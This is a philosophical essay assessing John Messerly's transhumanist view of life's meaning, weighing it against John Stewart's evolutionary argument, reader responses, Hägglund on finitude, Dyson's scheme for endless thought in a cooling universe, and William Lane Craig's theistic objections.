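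It matters a great deal whether being "a part" means being there. Messerly suggests that it does in the essay read aloud on Reasonable Faith, where he says that even if our descendants have a glorious future, "we don't know if we'll be part of it". On this reading, nearly everyone who has ever lived has already missed that future, unless technology can someday bring back the dead. Their lives could still have had some meaning, since Messerly allows that to mortals, but they would not share in the happy ending. It would also be hard to see how that ending could make *all* life deeply meaningful.

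Or it might mean helping to bring that future about. This fits his remark that we find our purpose by "playing our small part" in the emergence of meaning, and it can include people who have already died. But a child who died of smallpox at two probably contributed very little, and most people cannot know whether their effects on the far future will be good or bad. This reading also weakens his argument about death. If contributing is enough to make a finished life deeply meaningful, death takes away less than he suggests. He may be allowing for this when he writes "deeply" here and reserves "fully meaningful lives" for our posthuman descendants.

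Belonging to the process of cosmic evolution would be too weak a condition for a meaningful life, since a torturer belongs to it as much as a nurse does. Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2014) distinguishes evolutionary and cosmological immortality from individual immortality, and Messerly could use a similar distinction. His argument about death requires that the individual live forever, and the survival of a process the individual once belonged to does not meet that requirement.

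### Hope

Nobody alive can know how things will turn out, but Messerly thinks this leaves room for hope. Our lives may already matter, later generations may find more meaning than we do, science and technology may rescue us, and life may at least come close to being completely meaningful. He writes that these hopes "help us to brave the struggle of life".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on hope describes two long-standing attitudes to hope. Philosophers who emphasised human progress have more often seen it as a virtue that helps people direct their actions towards what is possible. Many ancient Greek writers associated it with ignorance and wishful thinking. Messerly's hopes include some of each kind. Hoping that our descendants will live better can guide what we do, because our actions affect them. Hoping that technology will save us could just as easily encourage us to wait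 for it. Hoping that our lives are already significant may comfort us, but it gives us nothing in particular to do. Messerly rightly doesn't offer any of these hopes as evidence, so the cosmic story leaves the question of ultimate meaning open.

### Stewart's argument from evolution's direction

In *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe*, John Stewart (2010) thinks that we can learn much more from evolution about what to do. Stewart belonged to a Brussels research group on evolution, complexity and cognition with which Messerly is also affiliated, according to the Live Forever Club.

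Stewart starts by observing that molecules combined into cells, cells into multicellular organisms, and organisms into societies. Human groups grew from families to bands, tribes and city states. Such cooperation is hard to explain, because free riders can take the benefits without contributing and so outcompete everyone else. Stewart thinks a "manager" solves this problem by restraining free riders and rewarding contributors, as DNA does for the cells in a body and governments do for citizens. Managers can keep some of the gains, so selection favours those that organise cooperation well. Larger groups also command more resources and can survive a wider range of challenges. Despite stalls and reversals, evolution therefore tends towards larger-scale cooperation and greater *evolvability*, the capacity to discover effective adaptations.

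This gives the forecast the mechanism that Messerly doesn't supply. But Stewart also argues that the mechanism will stop working once a single global society exists, because that society will have no immediate competitor to force it to improve. Its members could go on using their technology to satisfy "stone age" desires, and evolution would advance further only if they decided to advance it. The competition that produced the past trend therefore ends roughly where the forecast begins, so even on Stewart's theory the trend is weak evidence about the far future, and Messerly seems right to be cautious.

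In a later paper, *The meaning of life in a universe whose ultimate origins are unknown*, Stewart (2026) argues that a universe with increasing evolvability must contain discoverable regularities, and that this largely overcomes David Hume's critique of induction. Hume argued that we cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past without already assuming that it will. Regularities that helped organisms adapt in the past don't obviously solve this problem, since we still have to assume they will last.

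Stewart is bolder about what we should do. He considers a speculative theory in which universes reproduce, with intelligent life creating new ones and tuning their laws to favour life. Humanity would then have a function in the same sense that an eye does. He says it is far too early to treat this as more than a possibility. Rival theories fit the same evidence, including many universes with different laws, or a simulation run by some outside intelligence. He still thinks we should commit ourselves now, because if such a process exists and depends on us, we could miss our chance to contribute by waiting for certainty. "Robust strategizing does not have to await robust science", he writes. He wants global cooperation, heavy investment in research into any larger process and, eventually, links with life from elsewhere.

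Stewart also wants people to use contemplative practices to free themselves from desires that evolution gave them. He lists friendship and romantic love, along with power, eating and social status, among the experiences that people pursue because of their evolutionary past. But Messerly wants us to become better friends and lovers, and he wants the future to contain more love. Stewart's theory gives more guidance, but Messerly would have good reason to refuse some of it.

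A trend cannot by itself give anyone a reason to advance it. The best-established trend in the universe as a whole is towards greater entropy, but nobody has a duty to increase entropy by wasting fuel. A function doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to fulfil it either. Sexual desire has the biological function of reproduction, but people who don't want children are not making a mistake. Julian Huxley's grandfather, T. H. Huxley, thought that ethical progress depends "not on imitating the cosmic process" but on "combating it", as quoted in *Evolution quotes*.

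Stewart accepts that facts alone cannot yield values. He adds the premise that intelligent organisms, once they understand their own evolution, will probably have life-affirming and meaning-seeking values at the deepest level. This avoids the fallacy, but to reach his conclusion he also needs to assume that organisms' actions are futile if their effects are only temporary, since in the long run it would be "as if they had never lived". Nagel's reply about the million years applies here too. Curing a sick child is worth doing even if no trace of it remains at the end of the universe. And a person with life-affirming values might not want every increase in cooperation. A very large dictatorship that punishes dissent and rewards loyalty, for example, could fit Stewart's description of a manager.

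The argument for committing early is stronger, because we often have to act before we know the facts. But its strength depends on what we would give up by committing and on what else might be true. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it might want something quite different from us. Stewart addresses this problem in his 2026 paper, where he acknowledges that current knowledge cannot rule out a potentially infinite number of hypotheses about the origin of the universe, including innumerable ones about gods. He applies methods for making rational decisions under radical uncertainty and finds that they broadly reinforce his earlier conclusions. Some of his advice seems sensible on almost any hypothesis, since surviving, learning and cooperating are useful for almost any aim. But someone who thought evolution had no direction would have the same reason to follow that advice.

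## How readers and critics responded

Academic reviewers seem to have written little about Messerly's book, and most responses to it and to his related essays are informal. These responses are weak evidence of how many people have used the book, because a teacher can rely on a survey book like this one for years without citing it in print.

The philosopher Stephen Leach included Messerly's book in a list of five he recommended on the meaning of life. Leach is an honorary senior fellow at Keele University and co-edited a book on what great philosophers thought about the subject. He liked Messerly's classification of answers, partly because few people have attempted one, but didn't comment on the transhumanist conclusion. Oxford University Press lists Messerly's website, Reason and Meaning, among the student resources for a philosophy textbook, next to two encyclopedia entries on the meaning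 of life, though this isn't a review of the book.

### Letters about cosmic evolution

The academics who wrote to Messerly about cosmic evolution generally thought he had been too cautious in his earlier paper, where he found good reasons to doubt that a more meaningful reality is unfolding. He quoted two correspondents in his 2015 essay without naming them.

One respondent, a "prominent European philosopher", agreed that the rational course is to move between hope and scepticism, but thought most people would be better off believing in a grand cosmic vision like Teilhard's. The philosopher saw no good in preaching to them about the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left. This claim is about how a belief affects people, so it could be right even if the vision is false. Acting on it would also require scholars to keep a serious doubt largely to themselves.

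The other, an English psychologist, said reading the paper was "almost a religious experience". He liked that it moved both God and humanity off centre stage, and he found it more optimistic than sceptical. He added, "It doesn't bother me that I won't be there", referring to the far future. The compliment is awkward for Messerly, who thinks death keeps our lives from being fully meaningful, because the psychologist was inspired by a future he expected to miss.

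The letters are weak evidence of what readers in general thought. Messerly chose two from many emails and comments, and he called the psychologist's the best he had received. People who dislike a paper also often don't write to its author. Stewart's papers show that at least one theorist publicly defends the bolder view that humans can use their knowledge of evolution's direction to guide their own future, but they don't show what most academics think.

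### A reader who rejected the conclusion

The long summary of the book by a reader is an unsigned review on a blog called The Mortal Atheist. The blogger strongly praises the book's survey and says that anyone who can read only one book on the subject should read this one. The blogger also shares Messerly's feeling that there is nothing wrong with loving life so much that you never want to let go, but rejects his conclusion about death.

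Messerly thinks people resist the defeat of death because it would destroy the worldviews they depend on. The blogger replies in *The Meaning of Life* that wanting not to die is one of the oldest human wishes. Stephen Cave's *Immortality* and Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* both argue that people have always pursued immortality, literally or through what they leave behind. On this view, transhumanism expresses the same old dread of death with better technology, and the "deathists" are a small minority.

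The blogger is right that the wish is ancient, but Messerly can accept that. He says *defeating* death would upset old worldviews, and many of those worldviews exist partly to satisfy the wish in some other way. Mike Perry (2013), in *Deconstructing Deathism*, grants that the thirst for a longer life is basic to human nature and uses this to defend immortality. He compares people who disparage immortality to Aesop's fox, who decided the grapes he couldn't reach must be sour. Neither Perry nor the blogger can settle much this way, because a wish can be old whether or not it would be good to fulfil it.

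The blogger also complains that Messerly ignores the philosopher Martin Hägglund, who argues that things matter to us because they are finite and fragile. Messerly could hardly have included Hägglund's *This Life*, which came out in 2019, six years after the paperback, but the argument is still worth testing against Messerly's view.

According to The Mortal Atheist's *This Life*, Hägglund starts from what it is to care about something. Caring about a person or a project motivates you to protect it, which makes sense only if it could be lost. A child told not to touch a priceless painting because it is fragile and irreplaceable has a reason to be careful, but would have none if nothing could damage the painting. Similarly, Hägglund argues that we have to decide what to do first because we can't do everything, whereas someone with endless time would never have to choose. In a passage in the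 Sydney Review of Books, he says that if he believed his time was infinite, "no normative obligation could have any grip on me".

That goes too far. An immortal whose hand was in a fire would have an urgent reason to pull it out, and she would have to act at once to save a drowning child, however many centuries she had left. She could also permanently lose her friends' love or the only copy of her novel. At most, Hägglund shows that caring requires something to be at risk, which needn't be the life of the person who cares.

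So Hägglund's argument works better against a perfect heaven, where nobody can lose anything, than against a pill that stops ageing. But Messerly hopes that we will eventually abolish all constraints on our being, and the closer his posthumans come to that, the less they will have to lose. Messerly could answer that people enjoy some things, such as music or a good joke, without thinking about losing them. This seems true, and it suggests that Hägglund mistakes one important kind of caring for the only kind.

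A common transhumanist reply is less successful. *Responding to Immortality Skeptics* (2008) asks why people who think that shortness makes life precious don't plan to die in a few minutes, since that would make their lives even more precious. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that shorter is always better, but Hägglund doesn't think that. The Mortal Atheist says he wants more of this life, and could consistently welcome another two hundred years of it.

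### Craig and the end of the universe

Craig's Reasonable Faith podcast of April 2015 is the most detailed attack on Messerly's position. He and Harris were responding to Messerly's short online pieces, not to the book or its longer arguments.

Craig calls technological immortality a "fairy story". Robotics and genetic engineering might prolong life for a while, and people might even escape to other galaxies before the Sun burns the Earth. But the universe will go on expanding and cooling, its stars will go out, and eventually there will be no energy to run a body or a machine. Craig had already given a timetable in *Transhumans, Immortality, and Zombies* (2013). By about 10¹⁵ years after the Big Bang, most ordinary matter will be in dead or failed stars and black holes. Protons will decay at around 10³⁷ years, though this is less certain because physicists have never observed a proton decaying.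 By 10¹⁰⁰ years, the black holes may have evaporated. Craig doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks God will end history first, but he argues that someone who relies on science alone has to expect it.

A secular critic writing in Philosophy Now also denies that life-extension technologies would make people immortal, and doubts that a person would survive gradual replacement by machinery.

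The best-known attempt to escape the heat death is Freeman Dyson's. In his 1979 paper *Time Without End*, the physicist asked whether life could think for ever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a mind is organised and not on what it is made of, so life could move from flesh and blood into something suited to extreme cold. In his model, a mind's speed of thought is proportional to its temperature, *T*, and the power it uses is proportional to *T*². A colder mind therefore thinks more slowly but uses less energy per thought, in proportion to *T*.

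Suppose a civilisation uses one unit of energy on its first trillion thoughts. It then halves its temperature and has another trillion thoughts for half a unit, halves it again, and so on. The total energy is

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 units,

and the number of thoughts has no limit. Each round takes longer than the last by an outside clock, but the thinkers wouldn't notice. They would have a problem with waste heat, because as a mind cools, its ability to radiate heat falls faster than its production of heat. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The civilisation would sleep for longer and longer periods, shedding heat while it slept. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could last for ever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

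The scheme only works if the surroundings keep getting colder. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call whatever causes this "dark energy". If dark energy stays constant, space will always have a temperature of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Nothing could usefully cool below that, so the energy needed for each thought would stop falling, and a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. The acceleration would also carry distant matter out of reach, so nobody could use it as fuel.

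Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman set out these problems in 2000 and argued that Dyson's plan fails even without acceleration. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, for example, and a clock uses energy. They also argued that a mind made from a finite amount of material has only a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. Dyson replied that this is true of digital minds, but that an analogue mind, which stores information in continuous quantities, might avoid repetition. This matters a great deal for Messerly because he needs meaning to keep growing without limit, and repeating the same thoughts forever would be unlikely to achieve that.

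But dark energy may not be constant. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that it has been weakening. Combined with other data, their measurements favoured a changing dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars they used. Physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery, and the highest figure fell to 3.2 when astronomers recalibrated one of the catalogues later that year. If dark energy eventually faded to nothing, the temperature floor would disappear too, and Dyson's scheme would face only the other objections. If it changed so much that it began to pull the universe together, everything might end in a hot collapse, which would be worse. We can't tell from measurements of dark energy so far which of these will happen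 over the next 10¹⁰⁰ years.

Craig overstates his case when he says that science shows endless life to be impossible. In 2013 he had more carefully called endless expansion the "most likely scenario" on present evidence. But he has found a serious gap in Messerly's argument. Messerly needs life to be endless, not just very long, and nanotechnology and genetic engineering do nothing about the fate of the universe.

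### Bigger minds, better minds

Craig disputes Messerly's hope that enlarging consciousness would bring unlimited goodness, saying, "You could have an evil infinite consciousness." He is plainly right. Expanding a mind does not in itself make it kinder, and a tyrant with a better memory and a quicker mind would be more dangerous.

Messerly's best reply is that the purpose he proposes also includes moral improvement. This shows that he isn't aiming at an evil superintelligence, but not that technology would help us avoid one. To show that, he would need to explain how technology makes people morally better, and asking "why can't it infinitely enlarge consciousness?" doesn't explain this.

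Craig also says that Messerly has no "ground" for infinite goodness, which is a separate complaint about what makes anything good. Messerly could answer as the objectivists in his survey do, that some things are worth caring about whether or not there is a god. Craig would reject that answer, but he doesn't argue against it in the podcast.

He is more persuasive when he says that Messerly "just asserts" the purpose of life. Messerly's September 2015 essay, which links that purpose to the possibility of infinitely long and good lives, at least suggests an argument: such lives would be the best possible, we might be able to help bring them about, and so we should try. That would be a reason to pursue the goal, though the claim that such lives are best would still need a defence. The argument would not show that this is *the* purpose of everyone's life, since a person who devoted herself to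 her children or to early music wouldn't have missed the point of living.

Near the end of the podcast, Harris reads out a passage in which Messerly calls Craig "a true enemy of the future". Messerly says that science will probably give us the immortality Craig wants, unless Craig's followers take us back to the dark ages. He also says that the defeat of death will end religion, because religion is based primarily on the fear of death.

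Craig replies fairly calmly that he encourages people to master evolutionary theory so they can decide whether they agree with it, and that he opposes the Enlightenment only insofar as it endorsed naturalism and human autonomy in opposition to God. He also doubts that computer scientists can produce anything like human intelligence, because brains don't work as computers do. That doubt is much less convincing now, since a machine can do a great deal of intellectual work without resembling a brain.

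He then accuses Messerly of the genetic fallacy, which is to dismiss a belief because of where it came from. The charge is fair if Messerly meant that religion is false because frightened people invented it. But in this passage he is mostly predicting that religion will disappear, and the origins of belief are relevant to that prediction. Still, the prediction looks doubtful. In *Responding to Immortality Skeptics*, a transhumanist calls radical life extension an important part of their own faith. In 2013, Craig himself saw no great theological problem with artificial body parts, provided that the soul stays attached.

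### Whether God meets the conditions

Craig argues that God supplies both the endless life and the unlimited goodness that Messerly asks for. Christians expect to live for ever, and Craig understands God to be infinite goodness itself, so people who spend eternity in relationship with God have both. He also complains that Messerly, by referring to "gods", puts God in the same class as Thor.

Craig raises a good challenge to Messerly's consistency. If endless life and unlimited goodness would make our lives fully meaningful when engineers provided them, why wouldn't they do so when God did? Messerly says only that full meaning requires these two conditions, however, and Craig adds that they are enough. Messerly might answer that the goodness has to belong to a person's own life, not just to someone they are close to. A Christian could reply that closeness to God makes people good.

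Craig does much less to answer Messerly's doubt about how a god could ground meaning. He says that a relationship with infinite goodness leaves our lives "infused with meaning", but this is hardly clearer than the idea Messerly questioned, that gods radiate meaning. In *Theism and the Meaning of Life*, Gianluca Di Muzio (2006) had already found a difficulty in Craig's earlier writing on the subject. He reads Craig as holding that a life has meaning by contributing to a higher plan. But once God's plan is complete and people are enjoying the result, they have no higher plan left to serve. If their lives still have meaning, then a life can be meaningful in itself, and Craig has to explain why an ordinary human life can't be.

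Craig can't simply say that ordinary lives end, because his own story shows that living for ever isn't enough to give life meaning. In it, an astronaut stranded on a barren rock tries to poison himself, drinks an immortality potion by mistake and is condemned to an endless, pointless life. John Danaher, in a reconstruction of the dispute published by IEET, the institute where Messerly is an affiliate scholar, adds that living for ever with a place in a higher plan isn't enough either, because a wicked god might plan to torture everyone for eternity.

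Craig would say that God isn't wicked, and that knowing a perfectly good being is worthwhile in itself. This is probably his best answer. But then love and goodness make life meaningful, and mortals can have some of both. Di Muzio imagines a woman who saves many people from famine and disease, in a world where God exists but has left her out of his plan, so her death is final. He thinks a good God would not regard her life as meaningless. An eternal life with the same goods would be more fortunate, but the two are related "as a good life to a better one".

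The passage on death that Craig reads out also allows mortal lives some meaning, but Craig misses this. He agrees "absolutely" with the passage and concludes that without immortality our lives and choices have no ultimate significance.

Craig thinks that life would be futile unless God guaranteed ultimate justice. In *Fairness and Futility*, Toby Betenson tries to turn Craig's premises against him, arguing that if God does guarantee justice, our actions become causally irrelevant and our lives are futile after all. If every victim will receive full justice whatever we do, it is hard to see what our efforts to help them add. A reply, *God and the Meaning of Life*, objects that Betenson's logic is inadequate and that he misunderstands Christian doctrine. A Christian could say that helping someone matters for the person helped and for the helper, even if God would have put things right eventually.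 But that means valuing the act for something other than its effect on the final outcome, which an atheist can also do.

Messerly's simplest objection to religious answers was that they may be false, and Craig doesn't try to show in the podcast that God exists. In *Why Depress People*, Craig explains that his argument that life without God is absurd is meant to make people look for God, not to make them believe. It may well start people looking, but someone who looks because heaven would satisfy Messerly's two conditions still needs evidence that heaven exists.
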